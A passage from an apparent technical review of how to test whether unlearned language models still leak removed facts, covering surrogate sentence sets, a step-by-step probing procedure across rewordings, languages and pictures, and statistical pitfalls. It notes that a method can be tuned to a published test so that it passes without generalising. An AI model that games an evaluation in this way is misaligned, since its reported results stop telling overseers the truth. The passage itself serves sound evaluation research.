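To create such sentences for any forget set, they fine-tune a copy of the original model on that set. They then have the model rewrite text repeatedly, favoring words to which the fine-tuned copy assigns higher probability, while an optimization step pushes the activations away from those of the removed text. A sentence enters the surrogate set if it reads fluently, its activations are far enough from those of the removed sentences, and fine-tuning raised its probability by at least as much as it did for the bottom quarter of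 the removed sentences.

Jia and colleagues compared surrogate sets of 100 sentences with the removed text, using three models, three forget sets, two removal methods and seven measures. In 77 of the 126 combinations (61.1%), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The surrogate sentences looked less forgotten than the removed text in 68 of these and more forgotten in nine. Differences this large were most common for the novel (38 of 42 combinations), followed by hazardous biology (22) and toxic comments (17).

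These results show that the measures depend on which sentences one tests, not that 61% of the knowledge survived. Without scores from a retrained model, we don't know how probable the surrogate sentences would be for a model never trained on the novel. The procedure also searches for sentences on which a measure is likely to fail, so the set doesn't represent what users type. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't need a representative set because one counterexample is enough to refute a measure. They argue that a good measure should report the worst result over the removed text and related text.

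*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a general test of reliability, shows the same selection effect. It started with four variants of each question and kept only those that at least one of seven models had failed. This helps expose weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate higher than it would be on variants chosen at random. Similarly, if an auditor keeps only the wordings that revealed facts in earlier models, the results can help find the form of question that reveals the most, but they no longer estimate how often removed facts return on average.

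### A procedure

The following steps combine these ideas with the results on query form.

1. **List the types of change and sample within each.** The types should include rewording, answer format, language, script, other names, linked facts, follow-up questions and, for models that accept them, pictures. Equal numbers from each type make sure that rare ones get tested. The tester can apply weights for real use afterward, when calculating the average.

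2. **Keep whole types out of the removal.** A new paraphrase may closely resemble the paraphrases used in training. If the removal used English and French questions, the test should include languages from other families as well as more English and French. If it used only text, the test should include pictures.

3. **Check that the meaning stayed the same.** Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then had one AI model check that the question asked for the same information, and another check that each version implied the other. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) gives the paraphrasing model explicit rules, such as keeping all numbers, names and requirements. For a removal test, the new version must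 also not contain a hint to the answer.

4. **Confirm that the original model could answer in that form.** Success in the original wording is not enough. Llama 3 got most of the paraphrases wrong for 21% of the TruthfulQA questions that it had answered correctly in the original wording. One correct reply isn't enough either if the model samples its replies, because some will be lucky and the later drop will look like forgetting. Several replies, or the probability of the correct answer, give a better check.

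5. **Put the same questions to a reference model** and calculate the residual access for each type. When comparing methods, the tester should first bring them to equal forgetting in the form used for the removal, as in Skow and colleagues' matched source forgetting.

6. **Report each type and the worst type as well as the mean**, with errors that account for several questions about the same fact.

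The measured leak rate of the worst question type tends to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. If all 20 types in a test truly leak 5% of the time, and the tester asks 100 independent questions of each type, the highest measured rate will average about 9%. To avoid this, the tester can find the worst type with half of the facts and measure its leak rate with the other half.

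A company that has removed facts about a private person usually won't have a reference model. It could instead ask its model the same questions about invented people with similar backgrounds to see how often the model guesses right, though this is only a rough substitute.

### What sampling cannot settle

Query forms are unlimited, so testers cannot list them all and sample from that list. Users can, for example, combine a photograph with a romanized question or ask for the answer as a riddle. The worst-form leak in a report is therefore the worst among the forms tested, and the true figure may be higher. The limit from 59 forms also applies only to the population from which the tester drew them.

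Machine-written paraphrases further narrow the range of questions tested. If one AI model writes all 59 questions, they may share its habits of phrasing, and the result is then weak evidence about questions people would write. Faghih and colleagues consider the variation in their paraphrases a lower bound on the variation among real users' questions. Using several models and some questions from real users would help, but similar questions may still tend to leak the removed fact together, in which case 59 of them provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent questions.

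Errors in judging the replies add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless replies, it will report at least one in 128 harmless replies with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%.$$

The reference model's score contains the same kind of error, which is another reason to subtract it. But subtraction cancels the error only if the judge makes as many mistakes on both models, and an unlearned model that writes gibberish or refusals may cause different mistakes. The choice of score also matters. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a false answer about a TOFU author could score highly on both word overlap and similarity of meaning. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* reports that small changes to a judge's instructions can alter its verdicts.

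Finally, developers can tune a method to a published test. RULE, the last method in the leak@k table, repeatedly samples replies to the questions in the forget set and trains the model against the ones that leak. It then does so well on the same TOFU questions that its $R$ is negative, which means it overshoots the reference model. This result shows that RULE withstands repeated sampling of those questions, but not what would happen if someone translated them.

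Jia and colleagues compare using surrogate sentences in the removal to training on a validation set, because it makes evaluation harder without really improving the removal. They add that a large, representative set of surrogate sentences could improve it. An auditor can reduce the problem by publishing the method for creating questions but writing new ones for each audit, and by not announcing which types of change the audit will include.
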